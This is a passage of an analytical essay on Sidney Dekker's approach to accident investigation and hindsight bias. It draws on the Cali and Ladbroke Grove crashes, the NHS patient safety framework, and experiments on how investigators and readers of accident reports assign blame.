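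Dekker compares this with the official analysis of a 1973 crash in Boston, in which an airliner hit a seawall short of the runway, killing all 89 people on board. The safety board described how small discrepancies had accumulated while the first officer was preoccupied with his flight director, an instrument that shows a pilot where to steer. This took his attention away from altitude, heading and airspeed. Dekker thinks investigators today would probably write "complacency" or "loss of situation awareness", and either label would be harder to check against the evidence than what the board wrote.

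But Dekker sometimes uses such terms himself. His worked example, about a crew surprised by their autopilot, ends with "loss of mode awareness" as one of its general concepts. He accepts a label if the investigator shows which remarks and actions support it and how they contributed to the outcome. Readers would also learn more if the investigator compared what the crew noticed with what other crews notice with the same displays, as the neutral observer criterion suggests.

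### Cherry-picking and micro-matching

Investigators can also distort evidence by taking it out of context. Dekker illustrates two ways of doing this with the 1995 crash of an American Airlines jet into a mountain near Cali, Colombia.

Cherry-picking means collecting similar-looking fragments from different moments and treating them as signs of a single condition. In the official report on Cali, investigators argued that the crew were in a hurry. They noted that the captain had asked the first officer to "keep the speed up in the descent", and that about ten minutes later the two pilots took four seconds to accept a different runway. Dekker thinks the investigators found hurry because they were looking for it. He objects that the fragments they used come from more than half an hour of flight, and that each had its own context.

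This objection is only partly convincing. When the crew accepted the new runway, the first officer said "we'll have to scramble to get down", so the investigators did not invent the haste afterwards. They still had to show that the haste affected the later mistakes. Dekker's own advice to lay out the crew's tasks to scale on a timeline would help, because the timeline would show how much the crew had to do in the time available.

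Micro-matching means comparing fragments of behaviour with rules or data that look relevant afterwards. The Cali report noted that one pilot had made a computer entry without checking it or getting the other pilot's approval, contrary to procedures. Boeing, the manufacturer, listed the displays that would have shown the aircraft turning left. Dekker replies that data can be physically available but not observable to someone busy with other tasks. He adds that when no rule or display fits the case, investigators can always fall back on "good airmanship".

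The unchecked computer entry was a process defect by the standard of written procedures, but this doesn't explain why the pilot departed from the rule or show whether doing so was unusual. If crews often skip the same check on flights that end safely, the omission may still have contributed to the crash, but it doesn't distinguish this crew from others. An investigator would have to study ordinary flights to learn how often crews skip the check.

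### Ladbroke Grove, step by step

On the morning of 5 October 1999, a commuter train leaving London's Paddington station passed signal SN109 at red and collided almost head-on with a high-speed train at Ladbroke Grove. According to Railway Gazette, both drivers and 29 passengers died. Lord Cullen, a judge, led the public inquiry, which published the first part of its report in June 2001.

The rules required Driver Hodder to stop at signal SN109, and the previous signal, SN87, had also shown yellow, which warns a driver to be ready to stop. Someone who held the old view might sum up the accident as his failure to stop. That summary doesn't explain why a man whose own life was at risk accelerated towards a red light, which Dekker's five steps are meant to do.

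The investigator first sets out the sequence of events by time and place, in the language of the trade and with as little psychology as possible. For Ladbroke Grove, the investigator would record that Hodder's train left Paddington, passed SN87 at yellow, accelerated, passed SN109 at red and hit the other train. The investigator should not write that Hodder "ignored the signal", because that assumes he saw the red light.

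The second step is to divide the sequence into episodes. The stretch between SN87 and SN109 is an obvious one, since the driver had to find and read the next signal there. Dekker concedes that the starting point is always a choice, and he wants investigators to explain theirs. Starting at Paddington is practical, but the background goes back to British Rail's remodelling of the tracks and signals between 1989 and 1992. It also includes the train company's decision in 1998 not to fit equipment that automatically stops a train passing a red signal.

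Next, the investigator finds out what the world looked like during each episode. SN109 was one of several signals on a gantry above the tracks. The inquiry found that its red light stayed hidden from an approaching driver for longer than those of the neighbouring signals. The sun was low behind Hodder, and its reflection could have made the yellow lenses look lit.

Railtrack owned the tracks and signals. Before the inquiry opened, however, its chief executive, Gerald Corbett, told the press that signal SN109 met industry standards for visibility, The Independent reported. This is micro-matching applied to equipment. A signal may meet a standard and still be hard to read from a moving cab in low sun.

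The fourth step is to identify people's goals, knowledge and focus of attention, because these determine which of the available data they notice. Hodder had qualified as a driver only about two weeks earlier. Other drivers had passed SN109 at red eight times in about six years, but the inquiry found that nobody had specifically warned Hodder about it. An investigator would also look for competing goals, such as keeping to the timetable, but should leave them out unless there is evidence that they affected him.

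Dekker describes people's actions as "an accurate window" on how they understood the situation. Hodder's acceleration suggests that he thought he could proceed, but a driver who never looked at the signal might have accelerated too. Cullen considered Hodder's state of mind in some detail. In a passage quoted in *Ladbroke Grove account*, a post to a system safety mailing list, he dismissed any idea that Hodder had knowingly passed a red signal. He concluded that Hodder more probably than not believed that the signal allowed him to proceed.

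The investigator turns to general concepts only in the fifth step, and must tie each one to specific evidence. The distinction between available and observable data fits this case and allows comparison with accidents in other industries. Dekker describes a Boeing 747 that crashed in a typhoon while trying to take off from a runway under construction. The runway still had the lights and markings of a working one, and pilots had complained for years that this could cause confusion. The head of the country's aviation authority blamed human error and said the lights and signs met international requirements.

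A finding that explains Hodder's behaviour might read as follows. Hodder probably accelerated after signal SN87 because he believed signal SN109 allowed him to proceed. SN109's red light came into view late, and low sun may have made its yellow lenses look lit. He was newly qualified, and nobody had warned him that other drivers had passed the same signal at red.

This finding gives the railway several things to change, but it is still uncertain. Hodder died, so nobody could ask him what he saw. Other drivers had stopped at SN109, so its position alone does not explain why he did not. Railway Gazette wrote that the unsafe layout appeared to be the "root cause". Dekker rejects that term because he thinks a root cause is just the place where someone stopped looking. An investigator could go on to ask why British Rail chose the layout, and why eight earlier incidents had not led to an effective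 remedy.

The case also shows that the *Field Guide* is not always a reliable source on accidents. Dekker writes that the investigation returned a verdict of "human error", but that does not describe the public inquiry's conclusions. Cullen published his explanation before the book appeared, so Ladbroke Grove illustrates Dekker's method but does not test it. A careful inquiry could evidently reach this kind of finding without his five steps.

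### Are counterfactuals always a mistake?

Dekker argues that stressing what people did not do "explains nothing about what actually happened, or why". He also thinks counterfactuals strengthen hindsight bias by making a confused situation look like a series of simple choices that people got wrong. Often the people involved did not experience a choice at all, and an apparent decision to continue may only have been people carrying on with what they were already doing.

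A complete ban on counterfactuals would not work, however, because causal claims depend on them. Calling a factor necessary for an accident means claiming that the accident would not have happened without it. Dekker himself uses a counterfactual when he writes that removing any one of the factors behind the Cali crash would probably have changed the sequence of events. He also tells investigators to include in their timeline the points where people "could have done something" to influence the outcome.

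Safety recommendations depend on counterfactuals too, and Dekker concedes that they may be useful for finding countermeasures. Ian Maxwell, who worked in Railtrack's safety and standards department, recalls preparing a new version of the signal-sighting standard when the inquiry's report was about to be published. That work made sense only if drivers would pass fewer red signals when they could see them better.

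Whether a counterfactual is useful depends on what it is meant to explain. "If the train had had automatic protection, it would probably have stopped in time" identifies a missing defence. "If Hodder had braked at SN87, the trains would not have collided" is also a reasonable causal claim, but it becomes misleading when investigators offer it as the reason he did not brake. Similarly, according to the official report on a 1994 crash at Charlotte, North Carolina, the aircraft could have escaped the windshear with the right pitch, thrust and landing-gear setting. That is useful information about the aircraft, but it doesn't explain what the crew saw or why they flew as they did.

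Even a good explanation of behaviour involves a counterfactual. Saying that Hodder passed SN109 because the red light was hard to see implies that he would probably have stopped if the view had been clear. Unlike "he should have stopped", this is a claim an investigator can test by comparing how drivers respond to clearer signals.

Some counterfactual thinking may reduce hindsight bias. In experiments, the bias shrank when people explained how other outcomes could have occurred, which meant working forward from the original situation to several possible endings. Dekker criticises a different kind of counterfactual, which works backward from the accident to the one action that would have prevented it.

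### Can an investigator get inside the tunnel?

Knowledge of the outcome affects Dekker's method from the start. In the first step, the investigator picks out events that contributed to the outcome. In the third, Dekker recommends choosing data according to how the accident ended, such as airspeed if the sequence ended in a stall warning. This is practical, since nobody can analyse everything, but it means that the outcome determines which facts seem relevant, as it did for Fischhoff's students. Investigators may therefore reconstruct the situation mainly from what mattered in the end and leave out whatever else was occupying the crew.

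Interviews with survivors can fill some of these gaps. Dekker recommends a procedure developed by the psychologist Gary Klein, in which people first tell their story without seeing any replay of the event. The interviewer then repeats the story back to check his or her understanding, and the two of them identify the critical moments. The interviewer shows recordings only when they examine those moments in detail, because a replay can alter what people remember. But survivors know the outcome too, and Fischhoff and Beyth's students misremembered their own forecasts even without a replay.

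Dekker admits that any reconstruction remains "a fictional story, an approximation", open to revision as new evidence comes in. He quotes Woods, who has more confidence in a reconstruction when it accounts coherently for all the known data. That is a reasonable minimum but a weak safeguard against hindsight bias, because a biased story will also be coherent if Fischhoff's explanation of the bias is right.

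Evidence recorded before the accident is more useful, because the outcome could not have influenced it. At Ladbroke Grove, this included records of the eight earlier occasions when drivers had passed SN109 at red, and the drivers' union's complaints that the signal was hard to see. Investigators chose these records after the crash, so they still need to compare SN109 with other signals. They could also show a film of the approach to drivers who do not know about the accident, and ask them at several points what they think the signal is showing.

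## What investigators have adopted, and whether it works

Dekker wrote for individual investigators, but his advice has since entered official guidance. This change is easiest to trace in health care. In 2003 the journal *Quality and Safety in Health Care* reprinted Fischhoff's account of his 1975 experiments. Henriksen and Kaplan (2003) applied the idea to medical error in *Hindsight bias, outcome knowledge and adaptive learning*, published in a supplement to the same journal. They warned that investigators who only retrace someone's decisions from a known outcome may miss why those decisions made sense at the time.

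### The English health service

In August 2022 the National Health Service (NHS) in England published a new framework for responding to patient safety incidents, which its standard contract requires providers to follow. The accompanying guide for investigators, *Patient safety incident investigation* (NHS England, 2022), cites the third edition of Dekker's *Field Guide* and adopts his "view from inside the tunnel". Its premise is that actions and decisions are consequences, not causes.

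An investigator who follows the guide gathers accounts from several perspectives and does not have to merge them into one correct version. The narrative should show how each decision made sense given what was known at the time. The report should avoid the word "cause", which lawyers associate with blame and liability. It also should not rank the contributing factors, because readers may think the ranking apportions blame.

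The guide avoids the word but still relies on the idea of causation, because it counts a hazard as contributory if the incident would "probably" not have happened without it. A footnote adds that investigators can usually be most certain about factors close to the incident in time or place, such as individual actions. An investigator who reports only the best-established factors may therefore focus on people at the sharp end again, without meaning to blame anyone.

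Coroners, who investigate unexplained deaths, still need evidence on causation. In *Patient Safety Incidence Response Framework (PSIRF)*, which discusses a 2026 debate, the law firm Bevan Brittan advises NHS organisations to cover causation.

*Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)*, a 2025 report by HSSIB, England's national body for health-care safety investigations, describes how the framework works in practice. Staff liked the move away from blame, but time pressure led many to rely on written statements instead of interviews, and the findings in weaker reports described what had happened but not why. By July 2025, 21,952 staff had enrolled on HSSIB's introductory course and 6,598 had completed it.

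HSSIB's teachers also found that beginners sort facts into categories such as tasks, tools and organisation without examining how these affect each other. The teachers called the categories "buckets", a word NHS England also uses when telling investigators how to organise their evidence. HSSIB interviewed only its own investigators and teachers, so its evidence about beginners is second-hand.

In January 2026, NHS England amended the training requirements in its *Patient safety incident response standards* (2022) for people who oversee incident responses. Rosemary Lim, an educator at HSSIB, says in HSSIB's *New blueprint for healthcare investigators could save lives* that investigations have continued to focus on individual fault because nobody had agreed which skills investigators need.

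### Wildland firefighting and aviation

Wildland Fire Leadership's *Learning to Learn from Accidents* (2022) traces a similar change in American wildland firefighting to reviews of two fires, Balls Canyon in 2005 and Little Venus in 2006. A guide to "facilitated learning analysis" (FLA) followed in 2007. The US Forest Service's *FLA Guide* presents the method as part of building a "Learning Culture" and covers group discussion and sand tables (models of the terrain).

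The Forest Service later went further in its review of the death of Luke Sheehy, a firefighter who parachuted into remote fires and was killed by a falling limb. Reviewers set out to "understand the rationale for the actions/decisions involved", and Wildfire Today reported that their "Learning Review" left out conclusions and recommendations. Omitting them stops reviewers from writing a verdict, but it leaves readers, who also know the outcome, to decide what should change. The Wildland Fire Lessons Learned Center's *How can we learn from the past* (2011) tells readers of accident reports to be aware of hindsight bias, but such warnings have done little in experiments.

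In aviation the idea is older than Fischhoff's work. Dekker, in *Punishing People or Learning from Failure?*, credits it to Paul Fitts and his colleague Jones, who studied pilots' errors just after the Second World War. They found that pilots confused the flap and landing-gear handles because the two looked and felt alike and were in the same place. Dekker also writes that many airlines later adopted a "no fault" policy, under which nobody questions a pilot who breaks off a landing.

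Dekker thinks aviation's systems for classifying errors lead investigators back to the old view. One of them, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, offers labels such as "poor decisions". He argues that investigators who use such a label judge the pilot without explaining anything. He also objects that the system directs them to supervisors, which only gives them another person to blame. But he undervalues classification. It lets an airline compare hundreds of incidents that would be hard to compare as separate stories, though investigators may stop once they have found a label.

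### Tests of investigators and their tools

One experiment suggests that this risk is real. *An illusion of objectivity in workplace investigation* (2019) tested the "Cause Analysis Chart", a common industrial checklist on which investigators tick the substandard actions and conditions that seem to have contributed to an event. Professionals and undergraduates searched a database of evidence about a simulated accident, then recorded its causes on either the chart or an open-ended form.

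People who used the chart identified the causes less accurately and held the worker more responsible. Professionals who used it also looked at fewer pieces of evidence. Some participants had first read that the worker or the equipment had an unsafe history, which biased their judgments whichever form they used. The chart differs from aviation's classification system, so the result does not apply directly to it, but it undermines the assumption that a structured form makes an investigator objective.

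Professional experience may not help either. In *Measuring base-rate bias error in workplace safety investigators*, MacLean and Dror (2023) gave professional investigators and students an event summary written to implicate a worker and a tyre equally. Both groups attributed more of the cause to the worker. Across this study and two earlier ones that used the same summary, the effect was 0.97 standard deviations for professionals and 0.32 for students. The professionals were nevertheless confident that they were objective.

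Much of the experience that might lead professionals to suspect the worker consists of earlier investigations, which may have had the same bias.

Training has had some success against a different bias. In the dissertation *Investigating Industrial Investigators*, MacLean (2013) ran mock investigations in which information about a worker's or a machine's safety record biased both students and professionals. Teaching them about tunnel vision reduced the effect. An organisation can also withhold a worker's record until the investigator has collected the evidence, but it can hardly hide the accident, so the result does not show that training would reduce hindsight bias.

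A later remedy had less effect. In *Investigating Workplace Investigators*, MacLean and Schael asked people to separate fact from opinion in a witness statement. Those who did this before judging the statement made fewer mistakes in telling the two apart, but their conclusions about the causes did not change.

None of these experiments varied how the event ended. Lea (2025), in *Producing effective and achievable safety strategies from adverse event investigations in healthcare*, describes an experiment with 212 participants that did. Each participant read about three fictional hospital incidents, together with the findings of an investigation. One incident ended in little or no harm, one in severe harm and one in death, and the researchers varied which incident had which outcome.

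Average ratings of staff responsibility rose from 2.99 out of 5 when there was little harm to 3.25 when the patient died. Ratings of the importance of investigating rose from 4.09 to 4.73, even though the events held the same lessons. Participants also chose from a list of recommendations, two of which were punitive. The table shows the share of each group who chose a punitive one.

| Group | Little or no harm | Severe harm | Death |
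|---|---|---|---|
| Public (100 people) | 25% | 27% | 34% |
| Health-care staff (71) | 13% | 13% | 25% |
| Experts in patient safety or investigation (41) | 15% | 12% | 24% |

Lea concludes that expertise reduces the bias without removing it. The experts held staff less responsible on average, but the share choosing punishment was higher when the outcome was death rather than little harm, by about ten percentage points among experts and about nine among the public. There were so few experts that their increase amounts to four people, so the study can't settle whether expertise reduces the bias.

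Investigators' working conditions may worsen bias. Bunn (2020), in *Making Sure Investigators Get It Right*, reports interviews with full-time investigators at an oil and gas company. Their workload peaked while they were drafting the report and its recommendations, when their energy was running low. This evidence consists of recollections from about a dozen people. Still, Bunn's proposals, such as adding a second investigator and giving investigators time off from other duties, would be sensible even without a proven effect on bias.

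### One accident, three reports

An investigation affects practice mainly through the people who read about it. In *Accident Report Interpretation*, Heraghty, Dekker and Rae (2018) tested whether telling the story of an accident differently in a report changes what readers want done.

They used a real accident on a London construction site. Two fitters were sealing a door high on a scaffold when one of them knocked a 3.8-kilogram tool off a bolt. It fell 16 metres through a gap and landed about three metres from an insulation crew, but nobody was hurt.

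The first report was the company's own, with identifying details removed. It recorded that the fitters had listed drop mats and tool lanyards in their risk assessment but had used neither. Heraghty wrote the other two. One analysed the strengths and weaknesses of five parts of the work, such as the morning briefing and the equipment. The other printed five people's accounts in full. They described a generator that drowned out the briefing, and mats that were useless because nobody could fasten them. The scaffold crew had moved on before fitting safety nets, to meet a deadline worth £20 million, and one fitter was on his 19th working day in a row.

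The researchers randomly assigned 93 staff from three construction companies to read one of three reports, 31 per report, and asked them for three corrective actions. Two coders classified the answers without knowing which report each reader had seen.

| Answers that focused on people | Company report | Systems report | Five accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punish someone | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Train or correct someone | 8 | 2 | 1 |
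| Counterfactual about a person | 15 | 6 | 4 |
| Total, and share of all answers | 27 (27.6%) | 8 (8%) | 5 (5.2%) |

More than half of the person-focused answers to the company report were counterfactuals such as "Workers should have used the tool lanyards", which do not propose an action. Without them, the totals are 12, 2 and 1, so the pattern stays the same.

The study's main weakness is that the reports differed in facts as well as style. A reader who does not know that the mats were useless has little reason to recommend better ones. Readers were also instructed on the forms to base their recommendations on the listed factors. The company report listed mostly things the workers had not done, while the report with five accounts listed seven organisational problems. Heraghty and colleagues argue that the style of a report determines which facts go into it. That may often be true, but a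 company could add the same background to a conventional report, and the experiment did not test that.

Heraghty also worked for one of the companies. The analysis used his coding, although the second coder agreed closely with it. In a stronger test, someone with no stake in the result would have written all three reports from the same list of facts.

The statistical test also counted each reader's three answers as if they came from different people. This exaggerates the evidence but probably doesn't explain the main result. Even if every reader had given three answers of the same kind, cutting the effective sample to a third, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. The result for punishment is much weaker, because as few as two readers could have written all four answers. If so, both would have received the company report by chance about 11% of the time.

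The experiment does not show which readers proposed better remedies either. The researchers counted safety talks and the reinforcement of working practices as system-focused, though both can be ways of telling workers to take more care.

Printing several accounts side by side can also leave factual disputes unresolved. One fitter said the job needed a ¾-inch wrench and the store had only the ½-inch size, while the other said the reverse. An investigator needs to find out which fitter was correct so that the company can buy the right wrench. NHS England's advice that differences in perspective need not be resolved should not apply to factual disagreements like this one.

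### Punishment and just culture

Some readers responded to the company report by asking for dismissals. Dekker thinks such responses make the next accident harder to prevent. His example is a ValuJet airliner that crashed after leaving Miami, killing 110 people, when oxygen generators in its cargo hold caught fire. Employees of a maintenance contractor had loaded the generators without safety caps, and prosecutors brought charges. An editorial in *Aviation Week and Space Technology* supported the prosecution on the grounds that people need some fear of being prosecuted if they don't do their jobs correctly.

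Dekker replies that fear stops people from bringing bad news to their managers, who then learn of a danger only after it has caused harm. He also notes that the mechanics' work card required them to cap any generator that was not "expended", meaning used up. The generators they were removing were "expired", meaning past their approved life, but many were still full and ready to fire, and no caps were available in Miami.

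This is a strong argument against punishing people for failing to fit caps they did not have. It would not excuse someone who knowingly signed a record falsely certifying that the caps were in place. Dekker goes too far when he calls it "a complete illusion" that an organisation can punish and learn at the same time. Whether people report a mistake depends on what they expect to happen to them, and an employer could protect those who report honestly while still dismissing someone for sabotage.

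The construction accident is a small piece of evidence for Dekker's view. Both fitters said they had checked their risk assessment for anything others could later use against them, so they were using a form meant to prevent accidents partly to avoid blame.

Cooper (2020) argues in *The Emperor has no clothes* for keeping individual duties and formal rules. He points out that employees of every rank have a legal duty to work safely, and he objects to Dekker's call for "safety anarchists" who trust people more than process. His example is deep-sea fishing, where skippers who decide alone keep fishing in dangerous conditions, and fatal incident rates halved under formal safety structures. This supports having rules, but it does not show that punishing people who break them makes fishing safer, and it is not a test of new-view investigations.

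"Just culture" is an attempt at a middle position, in which an organisation protects people who make honest mistakes but still holds people responsible for conduct such as recklessness. Patient Safety Solutions' *NHS Serious Incident Response Framework* (2022) describes NHS questions for deciding what to do about an individual, including whether the person missed training that colleagues received, whether senior staff failed to supervise, and whether there were mitigating circumstances. Patient Safety Solutions considers the most important question to be whether someone else in the same circumstances might have acted the same way.

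This is close to the neutral observer criterion and has the same weaknesses, since colleagues may know the outcome or share the same unsafe habit. Each employer must also decide much of what "just culture" means. *How effectively has a Just Culture been adopted* (2023), a study of one NHS trust, recommended that the trust define an agreed vision of it.

According to Bunn, many organisations use an investigation's findings to decide on sanctions. That gives witnesses a reason to be guarded, however kindly the investigator treats them. Keeping the disciplinary process separate would help, but only if employees believe that what they say will not reach it.

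Hindsight can also lead courts to judge organisations unfairly. HSM's *Cognitive bias and defending health and safety investigations*, a trade-press article written from the defendant's side, complains that judges have disregarded decades of safe operation to find an "accident waiting to happen". Neither a long safe record nor a single accident proves how well a company managed its risks. To punish a company fairly, a court has to ask what its managers could have known beforehand, just as it would for a mechanic.

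### Do later accidents become rarer?

There is no good evidence yet that investigations of this kind reduce later accidents. Cooper wrote in 2020 that no peer-reviewed study had shown whether the new view improves safety or prevents injuries. He was criticising a broad group of programmes, most of them for managing everyday work rather than investigating accidents. Le Coze (2022), in *The ‘new view’ of human error*, finds three different versions of the new view in Dekker's writing, which makes it harder to define what a study should test.

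Some defenders, including Dekker and Tooma (2021), argue that injury rates are a poor measure of safety. In *A capacity index to replace flawed incident-based metrics for worker safety*, they propose instead measuring an employer's capacities, such as knowing about hazards and providing resources to deal with them. Their criticism has some merit, because serious accidents are rare and employees may hide minor ones. But a high score on such an index would be evidence of safety only if it predicted fewer deaths or injuries.

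The older methods have not passed this test in hospitals either. Lea reviewed research on hospital investigations, most of which used root cause analysis, a method that traces an event back to underlying causes. Fewer than 7% of the recommendations were "strong" ones, such as standardising equipment or simplifying a process. None of the studies fully reported how often incidents recurred, and the review found no evidence that investigating and making recommendations had improved care. Lawton (2018) argues in *It Ain't What You Do (But the Way That You Do It)* that poor application is not a reason to dismiss older approaches. The new view deserves the same allowance, but not indefinitely if it produces no results.

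*A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (2020) blames the whole field for this lack of evidence. It argues that safety theorists have stopped competing empirically and instead fight each other "with keynotes and editorials".

IHPN's *PSIRF in the independent sector*, a publication on private providers' experience of the NHS framework, includes one encouraging result. At one provider, inpatient falls dropped from 36 in the year to March 2024 to 14 the next year, with little change in the number of days patients spent there. The drop is probably too large to be chance alone. But there was no comparison group, and a provider may start a project to reduce falls after an unusually bad year, when the number would tend to drop anyway. Staff also reviewed all the falls together and tested changes in repeated cycles, so we can learn little from the result about investigating single accidents.

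The results in firefighting are no clearer. The Forest Service reviewed its accidents from 2007 to 2016, the decade after the first learning-analysis guide, and Wildfire Today lists the question of why deaths and injuries were continuing among the review's themes. Nobody knows how many people would have died without the learning analyses, so the continuing deaths don't prove that the analyses failed.

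The largest attempt to evaluate the NHS framework is Nottingham University Business School's *The Response Study*, a national project scheduled to run from May 2022 to August 2025. It examines how the framework is put into practice and what impact it has. Reporting systems detect only a minority of incidents, and staff may report more of them if they become less afraid of blame. Recorded incidents could then rise even as care became safer, so researchers would need a measure of harm that does not depend on staff reports, such as a check of patients' records.
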